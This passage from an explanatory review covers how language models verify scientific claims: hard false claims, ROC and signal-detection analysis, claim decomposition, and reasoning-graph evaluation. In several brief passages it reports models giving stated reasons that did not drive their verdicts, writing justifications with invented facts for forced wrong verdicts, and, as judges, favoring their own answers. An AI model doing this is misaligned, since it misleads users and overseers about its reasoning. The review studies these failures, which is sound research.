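The trial reports came from the dataset NLI4CT, the tables from SCITAB and the charts from SciVer. Liu and colleagues tested eight proprietary models on the hard claims and on about 200 true and 200 ordinary false claims from each dataset. The table shows the percentage of false claims that each model rejected, with ordinary claims before the arrow and hard claims after it:

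| Model | Trial reports | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1 → 88.7 | 93.0 → 91.0 | 92.5 → 87.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.1 → 84.7 | 92.0 → 82.5 | 84.5 → 73.4 |
| o4-mini | 91.1 → 76.8 | 88.0 → 77.0 | 87.8 → 63.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.1 → 73.4 | 81.0 → 67.0 | 59.2 → 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6 → 73.9 | 89.0 → 74.0 | 87.3 → 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6 → 82.3 | 91.5 → 83.5 | 90.6 → 76.1 |
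| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6 → 86.2 | 92.5 → 89.5 | 94.8 → 83.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.1 → 84.7 | 90.5 → 87.5 | 91.1 → 85.9 |

Every model did worse on the hard claims. GPT-5.4's score fell by 2.0 to 5.4 points, while Gemini 3.0 Flash's fell by 12.7 to 26.7. For trial reports, the paper's text gives drops of 3.0 to 12.7 points across the models, but its own scores show drops of 5.4 to 14.2.

Some of the small drops in score could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues put the sampling uncertainty at ±3 points, about one standard error for a single score. With samples this small, two scores have to differ by roughly 5 to 8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The drops of 2 to 3 points for GPT-5.4 and the Claude models on tables are well below that, but Gemini 3.0 Flash's drops are well above it.

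The researchers also tested the open Qwen3 models. On tables, with the least random setting, the smallest model rejected 86.5% of ordinary false claims but only 27% of hard ones. The gap shrank steadily with model size, to 8 points for the 32-billion-parameter model. On trial reports, that model still had a gap of about 20 points, rejecting 93.6% of ordinary false claims and 73.4% of hard ones.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models use the shortcut by default, but the falls in score alone don't identify the cause. A verifier that checks every part of a claim but makes more mistakes on difficult parts would also do worse on these claims. No model in the table always used the shortcut, since it would then have accepted every hard claim and scored 0%, and the lowest score is 50.7%. If the shortcut were the only reason for Gemini 3.0 Flash's fall on charts, the model would have used it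 about 31% of the time (1 − 60.6/87.3).

Length and writing style don't seem to explain the models' scores on the hard claims. The hard claims are longer than the ordinary ones, but rewriting 50 ordinary false claims per dataset in a longer, more formal style barely changed the scores. GPT-5-mini wrote the hard claims, and its style might have made them easier or harder to check, so the researchers had Gemini 3.0 Flash reword 50 of them per dataset. GPT-5-mini's own accuracy stayed at 86% on trial reports, fell from 82% to 74% on tables and rose from 66% to 78% on charts, so the rewording had no consistent effect.

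This second check covers only the wording, though. GPT-5-mini also selected the errors, and rewording leaves them in place. Some models may be better than others at detecting the kinds of subtle error it selected.

### Supplying the facts and the inferences

A model might accept a hard claim because it missed a relevant fact, or because it had the facts but didn't combine them. To find out which, Liu and colleagues gave the models parts of the graph along with the evidence:

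| Added to the evidence | Effect on accuracy for hard claims |
|---|---|
| Observations | No change on trial reports, a slight gain on tables, a loss on charts |
| Observations and context statements | Moderate gains |
| The whole graph | Nearly perfect on trial reports and tables, no better than without the graph on charts |

Supplying the facts didn't help consistently, which suggests that the models weren't failing to find them. This is plausible, since each claim came with a single trial report, table or chart. Supplying the whole graph did help, but this is weaker evidence that the models can't combine facts. The graph contains the correct version of the statement that GPT-5-mini corrupted, so the model only has to detect that the claim conflicts with it. This makes a hard claim much like an ordinary false one. The results also leave out true claims, so they don't show whether the extra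 text made models reject more of those too.

Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) found a similar gap between knowing facts and combining them in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*. One of their examples is a patient with severe kidney disease who takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. Six models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to judge whether statements about a treatment's expected benefits followed from descriptions like this one. The models averaged 4% accuracy, although all but the smallest were at least 96% accurate when asked directly whether such treatments were safe.

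The 4% figure probably overstates the problem. There were only ten examples of this kind, and the expected answer was always that the description contradicted the benefits. One model answered "neutral" on the metformin example, which counted as wrong, but that answer is defensible because a dangerous dose can still lower blood sugar.

### Acceptance thresholds and the ROC curve

Liu and colleagues next tested whether better instructions would help. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash five prompts: a plain one, one with the open-world rule, one with the closed-world rule, and versions of the last two that told it to split the claim into parts first. The results are easier to interpret if a verifier's ability to distinguish good claims from bad ones is considered separately from how readily it accepts a claim.

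An invented verifier scores 100 supported claims and 100 unsupported ones, and accepts those that score above a cutoff:

| Cutoff | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 8 |

Raising the cutoff prevents false acceptances but causes more false rejections. Plotting each row as a point, with unsupported claims accepted on the horizontal axis and supported claims accepted on the vertical axis, gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the cutoff moves the verifier along the curve. A better verifier has a higher curve because it accepts more supported claims for the same number of false acceptances. Random guessing produces a diagonal line.

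The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random supported claim scores higher than a random unsupported one. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0.5 for guessing.

A language model that returns only a verdict has no visible cutoff, but its prompt can act like one. Gemini 3.0 Flash's results under the five prompts formed a smooth curve. It accepted the most claims when it split them and applied the open-world rule, and the fewest when it split them and applied the closed-world rule, with the plain prompt in the middle. Stricter prompts made it reject more hard claims but also more true ones. Even under the strictest prompt, it was less accurate on hard claims than on ordinary false ones.

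Under the open-world rule, the model should still reject the hard claims, because the evidence is supposed to contradict them. The open-world prompt may have made the model more likely to accept claims in general, or some of the hard claims may go beyond the evidence without contradicting it.

Training had a similar effect to strict prompts. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of this kind, it rejected more claims overall but didn't get better at reasoning about them.

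### Whether the models share one curve

Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell on the same curve as Gemini 3.0 Flash. Liu and colleagues infer that model families differ in how readily they accept claims but not in underlying ability, and that all of them share a reasoning limit that prompts can't overcome.

The published scores allow a rough test of this. Signal detection theory, which Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, explains for language models, measures the ability to tell two groups apart separately from the tendency to give one answer. If *H* is the share of supported claims a verifier accepts and *F* the share of unsupported ones, its sensitivity is

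*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For the invented verifier with a cutoff of 0.5, *d′* is 1.04 − (−0.67) = 1.71. The other two cutoffs give nearly the same value, because they lie on the same curve. The table gives *d′* for four of the tested models, calculated from their acceptance rates for true claims and hard false ones:

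| Model | Trial reports | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash have similar sensitivity, as Liu and colleagues concluded, but GPT-4o-mini's is much lower. On tables, GPT-4o-mini accepted 58.5% of true claims and 33% of hard false ones, while GPT-5.4 accepted 75.5% and 9%. A difference in threshold can't explain why GPT-4o-mini did worse on both counts. GPT-5.4 also beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on both counts in all three datasets, but that lead is less certain because each value in the table could be off by about 0.3.

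If sensitivity differs this much between models, a better model can raise the curve even if a better prompt can't. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of a limit on prompting Gemini 3.0 Flash than of a limit on language models in general. All the tested models also have stronger successors.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) found the same pattern on a different task in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They measured how well 13 models distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones. This ability varied greatly between models, while system prompts mainly changed how readily the models refused.

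A setting can change both a model's threshold and its sensitivity. Cacioli expected that temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, would change only the threshold in three small models. Raising it also increased the AUC, a measure of sensitivity, by 0.07 to 0.15. A prompt that makes a model split a claim into parts changes what the model writes before its verdict, so the prompt could also affect sensitivity.

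The threshold at which a verifier accepts a claim greatly affects its results. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied five verifiers to the same AI-written answers. The verifiers judged between about 3% and about 18% of the citations unsupported. On claims from SciFact, three of them had nearly the same AUC (0.87 to 0.90) but accepted 90%, 46% and 25% of the supported claims.

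A cutoff that works on easy errors can fail on hard ones. Goo and colleagues set a cutoff that caught 90% of unsupported citations when the cited passage was a different part of the same paper. The same cutoff caught only 37% of the unsupported claims in SciFact, where the passages are on topic. Anyone choosing a cutoff therefore needs examples of the errors they expect.

### Splitting a claim into atomic facts

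The obvious way to apply the closed-world rule is to split a claim into atomic facts and check each one separately. An atomic fact is a short statement with one piece of information. Splitting the claim can prevent a verifier from overlooking a detail. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when its model left a complex claim whole, the verifier often accepted it on partial evidence.

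But splitting a claim can also lose a qualifier. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." One existing method splits this into "France has a population of 64.5 million" and separate facts for the date and the exclusion. A source that gives a different figure for France including its overseas departments would then seem to contradict the claim.

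Losing a qualifier can also make a false claim look supported. Suppose a trial of drug X included women over 80, and the drug relieved pain in women overall but not in that age group. Splitting the claim "Drug X relieved pain in women over 80" could produce "Drug X relieved pain in women" and "The trial included women over 80". The trial supports both of these statements but not the original claim.

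*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature guaranteeing that splitting a claim preserves its truth. TriQua addresses this by attaching qualifiers, such as dates and exclusions, to the main fact. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) instead splits the claim and then compares the retrieved evidence with the full claim again.

Splitting also makes a verifier stricter, since wrongly rejecting one part of a true claim means rejecting the whole claim. If a claim has five parts and the verifier correctly accepts each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it accepts the whole claim only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). In TriQua's tests on short claims with the evidence supplied, checking the whole claim worked best. With one Qwen3.5 model, this had an F1 of 87.6, compared with 83.5 for splitting the claim into facts with qualifiers and 81.5 for splitting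 it into plain facts. Most of the gap came from supported claims that the split versions rejected.

Vinod and Erk (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking*, found a benefit from splitting in a system that also returns to the original claim. It works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the claim into facts of at most 25 words.
2. For each fact, the system finds the most similar passage of about 420 characters in the source, and a small verifier estimates the probability that the passage supports the fact. At 0.80 or above, the fact counts as supported, and at 0.25 or below, as refuted.
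3. If the probability is in between, the system searches trusted medical websites and asks the verifier again with the added evidence.
4. A judge model receives the supported and refuted facts along with the original claim and source, and gives the final verdict.

On 300 biomedical claims, the full system had an F1 of 66.7. It scored 60.3 without splitting, and 52.1 with a majority vote over the facts in place of the judge. A majority vote is a poor way to apply the closed-world rule because it accepts a claim with two supported parts and one false one. The judge can reject such a claim, and can also detect a qualifier lost in the split. But Vinod and Erk didn't test the rule that every fact must have support, so the result doesn't show how much the judge improves on that rule.

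The cutoffs can also label a fact as refuted when the source never mentions it, because the small verifier estimates only whether the source supports a fact and may score an unmentioned one below 0.25.

The web search is a bigger problem for checking citations. If the cited study supports only part of a claim, the system can find support for the rest on a medical website. It may then accept a true claim that the study doesn't establish.

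## Whether the explanation justifies the verdict

Many verifiers explain their verdicts, but a verifier can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. For example, the claim that higher doses of drug X reduced pain in 40 older women with knee arthritis should be labeled *not enough information*, because the women's doctors chose the doses. A verifier could give that verdict on the grounds that 40 women are too few, even though the claim is only about those 40 women. The same verifier might then accept that higher doses reduced pain in a trial of 4,000 women whose doctors also chose the doses.

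A model can also give a good reason that had nothing to do with how it reached its verdict. A model trained on articles debunking hydroxychloroquine may reject the claim because of those articles, then correctly explain that the study used infected cells, not patients. That explanation is no evidence that the model would detect the same problem in an unfamiliar study.

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes this from *plausibility* (whether people find the explanation coherent) and *utility* (whether it helps them, for example to make better decisions). People can be persuaded by an unfaithful explanation, and a faithful one can reveal that the model reasoned badly.

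*GenAI vs. Human Fact-Checkers* (Tai, Patni and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o rated credibility accurately but gave weak reasons. The model rated articles and videos that US state legislators had shared, and reached a macro-F1 of 0.82. Its explanations mostly concerned how detailed the text was, how good its references were and whether its language was biased. Misleading framing, the problem most like a distorted study, came up in only 24 cases. A misleading text with many details and a neutral tone could pass such a check.

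A system can also do well on verdicts without giving any reasons. Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, tested systems on 1,752 health claims. A classifier that read only the claim and returned only a label had a macro-F1 of 0.56, while the best language model that also had to write out evidence scored 0.48.

### Do explanations reflect how a model decides?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps to predict what the model will do next. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. A second model then predicted the first one's answer for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. The measure is the share of the second model's errors that the explanation removes:

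(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, or 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the error. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from another model that had given the same answer, so it probably contains some information about the model that an outsider lacks.

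Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead and gave as its reason a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, it chose to swerve.

None of these tasks was fact-checking, but the contrast test with randomized doses would apply the same idea to it. If a verifier's explanation for rejecting a claim was that doctors chose the doses, but it still rejected the claim for the randomized trial, its first verdict was based on something else.

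*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) studies fact-checking with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model that fills in its whole answer over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Even when the prompt asked for the justification first, the model settled on a verdict within the first few steps and filled in the justification afterwards. When Devasier fixed the verdict to the wrong answer and let the model write the rest, the justification supported the wrong verdict in 56% of cases, usually with faulty logic or invented facts, and contradicted it in the other 44%.

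The justification can affect the verdict too. When Devasier gave the model the flawed justifications and had it fill in only the verdict, its accuracy was 57%, compared with 97% with human-written justifications. These results come from one small model of an unusual type, so they may not apply to models that write their reasoning before the verdict.

### A graph of the reasons

Faithfulness is hard to establish from outside a model. A more modest question is whether the written reasons would justify the verdict, whatever produced it. In *Beyond Verdicts*, published in August 2026, Ghafoor and colleagues tested this on 84 false claims from MissciPlus. They represent each explanation as a typed reasoning graph, in which every piece of text has a defined role. The chloroquine study can illustrate the parts:

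| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The statement under test | Hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. |
| Study context | The design, population or setting | The researchers infected monkey cells with the SARS virus. |
| Study finding | What the study reported | Chloroquine strongly inhibited infection. |
| Supporting premise | Why the claim doesn't follow | A result in cells doesn't establish an effect in patients. |
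| Fallacy | The type of error, from Missci's nine classes | Composition |

Whereas Missci's fallacious premise would close the gap between study and claim, the supporting premise points it out.

Each path from the claim to its rejection consists of a context, a finding, a premise and a fallacy, so an explanation with three objections can contain three paths. GPT-5 extracts the paths from both the experts' and the models' explanations. It has to copy the text word for word, which prevents it from improving a weak argument. It also drops any objection that doesn't fit one of the nine classes, so some good reasons may be lost.

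### Matching and checking the paths

Ghafoor and colleagues first compare the model's paths with those from the expert's explanation, pairing them one to one by fallacy. A language model rates how similar the corresponding texts are, from 0 (different topics) to 5 (completely equivalent). Two texts can score 3 even if they take opposite positions on the same point, so the result depends on the minimum score the researchers count as a match.

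A path without a match in the expert's explanation goes through three further checks:

1. **Grounding.** Are the path's statements true of the study? GPT-5 writes five factual questions about each statement, and the system checks them against the study. One of the researchers then reviews the results.
2. **Relevance.** Does the path address what the claim asserts? Three language models score this from 0 to 2.
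3. **Sufficiency.** If its statements are true, does the path justify rejecting the claim? The same models score this from 0 to 2.

The path is accepted only if it is grounded and gets a 2 for both relevance and sufficiency.

The claim that drug X reduced pain in the 40 older women shows how a path can fail each check. "A third of the women dropped out" isn't grounded, because the study doesn't report this. "The trial included no men" is grounded but irrelevant to a claim about women. "The women rated their own pain" is grounded and relevant but doesn't show that the claim goes beyond the study. "The doctors may have given higher doses to women in less pain" passes all three checks, assuming the study describes how the doctors chose the doses.

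A model's explanation may not be grounded in the text it refers to. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models to name something missing from the description of an option they had ruled out. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the supposedly missing information was in the description.

### Verdicts on the 84 claims

The models received either the full study or selected passages, with a short or a detailed prompt. The table gives the percentage of claims that received each verdict, averaged over three runs. Claude Opus 4.7 gave no verdict in a few cases.

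| Model | Evidence and prompt | Rejected | Not enough information | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Full study, short | 32.5 | 46.8 | 20.6 |
| GPT-5 | Full study, detailed | 74.6 | 9.5 | 15.9 |
| GPT-5 | Passages, detailed | 69.0 | 11.9 | 19.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Full study, short | 19.8 | 45.6 | 32.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Full study, detailed | 44.6 | 15.7 | 38.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Passages, detailed | 48.0 | 21.8 | 26.6 |
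| Qwen3-32B | Full study, short | 39.7 | 29.8 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Full study, detailed | 73.4 | 2.8 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Passages, detailed | 77.0 | 3.2 | 19.8 |

Most of GPT-5's large apparent gain from the detailed prompt comes from a change in how the model labeled its objection. With the full study, rejections rose by 42 points, while *not enough information* verdicts fell by 37 points and acceptances by only 5. For Claude Opus 4.7, the detailed prompt more than doubled rejections and slightly increased acceptances.

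The wording of the labels probably explains much of this. The prompt that Ghafoor and colleagues published, apparently the detailed one, instructs the model to list anything the claim has distorted or exaggerated, and defines "Incorrect" to include claims that misrepresent the study. Under the stricter definitions used for SciFact, many of these claims would be labelled *not enough information*, because the study doesn't contradict them. A model that chose this label with the short prompt may have interpreted the study correctly.

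Accepting a false claim is an error under either definition. When given evidence, GPT-5 did best with the full study and the detailed prompt, but still accepted about one claim in six. Claude Opus 4.7 did worst with selected passages and the short prompt, accepting 48.8%. Without evidence, the three models accepted only 5% to 13% of the claims. The older models on MissciPlus also accepted fewer claims without evidence.

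Small differences in the table mean little because, with 84 claims, chance can move a rate of 75% by about 9 points in either direction. GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B are therefore about equal on the full study with the detailed prompt. Newer models have replaced all three models. The ranking is unclear even within one family, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 76.2% of the claims in a single run with the full study, far more than the larger Claude Opus 4.7.

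### The reasons behind the rejections

Ghafoor and colleagues then examined the explanations for the claims that each model had rejected:

| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with at least one expert-like path | 32.1% | 8.3% | 15.5% |
| Number of paths | 158 | 84 | 127 |
| Paths matching the expert's | 19.0% | 11.9% | 10.2% |
| Other paths that passed all checks | 62.7% | 75.0% | 70.1% |
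| Total accepted | 81.6% | 86.9% | 80.3% |
| Not grounded | 6.3% | 6.0% | 8.7% |
| Grounded, but not clearly relevant and sufficient | 12.0% | 7.1% | 11.0% |

The first row is a share of all 84 claims, so a model loses points there whenever it fails to reject a claim. This is why Claude Opus 4.7 is far behind Qwen3-32B in that row but slightly ahead in the share of paths that match the expert's. Claude's 86.9% covers only the claims it rejected, which may have been the easier ones, and leaves out the reasoning that led it to accept so many of the others.

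With the detailed prompt, GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B rejected similar numbers of claims, but GPT-5 gave an expert's reason for about twice as many. A test of verdicts alone would not have shown this difference.

### Why a different reason can be right

Most of the accepted paths don't match the expert's. A false claim in Missci can have several gaps, and any one of them is enough to reject it. Even the trained annotators often missed some. A fact-checker writing for the public also has no reason to list every objection.

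In a case about hydroxychloroquine, the expert's graph contained only a hasty generalization. The model found it and added a fallacy of exclusion with its own premise. The addition passed all three checks, so counting it as an error would have penalized the model for a more complete answer.

Some unmatched paths may also contain the expert's point, but with a different fallacy label. The models often disagreed about the fallacy class, with a kappa of 0.43 to 0.51.

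A match also doesn't prove that the model worked out the reason from the study, because the experts' articles may have been in its training data. To check for this, Ghafoor and colleagues also tried ten newer false claims from 2025 and 2026. GPT-5 matched the experts more often on these (64.7%) than on the original claims, the opposite of what memorization would predict, but ten claims are too few to rule out memorization.

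### Who built and judged the graphs

GPT-5 is one of the models under test in this study, but it also extracts the paths, writes the grounding questions and helps judge relevance and sufficiency. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to worry about this overlap. In that study, eight newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered clinicians' questions and ranked all eight answers without knowing which model wrote each one. All eight favored their own answers, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did.

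The judges in *Beyond Verdicts* accepted a larger share of Claude's paths than of GPT-5's, so they didn't obviously favor GPT-5. GPT-5 leads in matching the experts, where its role as extractor matters more. If it is better at dividing explanations in its own style into paths, it could recover more of its own reasons than of the other models'.

The judges' instructions may also have made them lenient. The prompt includes the expected verdict, "Incorrect", and instructs the judges to assume that the path's statements are valid. They must also check whether the same statements could support another verdict, which should catch objections that justify only *not enough information*. But a judge given the expected verdict may fill in a missing step without noticing.

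One researcher extracted the experts' reasons from the articles and reviewed the grounding results. That person knew which model had written each path, and nobody repeated the work independently. For Qwen3-32B, the automatic check found 63 unmatched paths to be grounded, and the researcher raised this to 103. Without those corrections, at most 60% of the model's paths could have been accepted, instead of 80%. The corrections may well be right, since many of the automatic questions were too general. But the paper's discussion of its limitations puts the effect of the review at 5 to 19 percentage points, while its results show 12 to 31.5.

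### The problem with testing only false claims

All 84 claims are false, so a program that rejected everything would get a perfect score for its verdicts, as Ghafoor and colleagues acknowledge. This makes the benefit of the detailed prompt even harder to interpret, because the prompt may only have lowered the threshold for rejecting a claim. When Glockner and colleagues asked older models to look for fallacies, the models reported them in most true claims as well.

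*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) shows that a test with only erroneous examples can be misleading. Zhang and Beheshti gave 15 open models pairs of clinical notes that differed in one sentence, which was correct in one note and contained an error in the other. Gemma 3 4B flagged 94% of the notes with errors, more than any other model, so a test with only those notes would have ranked it first. But it also flagged 93% of the correct notes, and its pair accuracy was the lowest, at 4.6%.

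Qwen3-32B had the highest pair accuracy, but at 28% it was barely better than guessing. It flagged 69% of the notes with errors and 49% of the correct ones. If half of all notes contained an error, about 41% of its warnings would be false alarms. Finding errors in clinical notes is a different task from comparing a claim with a study, so these rates don't apply directly to fact-checking. But they show that a model can catch most errors without being good at distinguishing correct notes from incorrect ones.

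Checking the cited evidence doesn't solve the problem, because a model that objects to everything will often have a valid objection when every claim is false. On the largest dataset, Zhang and Beheshti looked at pairs of notes in which a model had flagged both. In an average of 70% of these pairs, the model had cited the sentence with the error in the erroneous note. In 38%, it had also cited the corresponding correct sentence in the other note as an error.

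Test sets like this one are a natural result of using fact-checkers' work. Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?* that "true" and "mostly true" verdicts make up only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes'. The questions people ask are more balanced. Wack and Warren collected posts that X users had asked the platform's chatbot, Grok, to verify. Of the posts Grok judged either true or false, it called 51.4% true. Grok makes mistakes, and few of these posts cite a study, but a verifier in public use would probably face many true claims.

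Ghafoor and colleagues suggest adding supported claims from a dataset such as SciFact. But those claims cite other studies and are written in a different style, so a model might tell supported claims from distorted ones by their wording. Missci's accurate premises would make a closer comparison. A verifier could receive the chloroquine study twice, once with the claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19 and once with the claim that chloroquine reduced infection in cell cultures. It should cite the study's use of cells as an objection to the first claim but not to the second.
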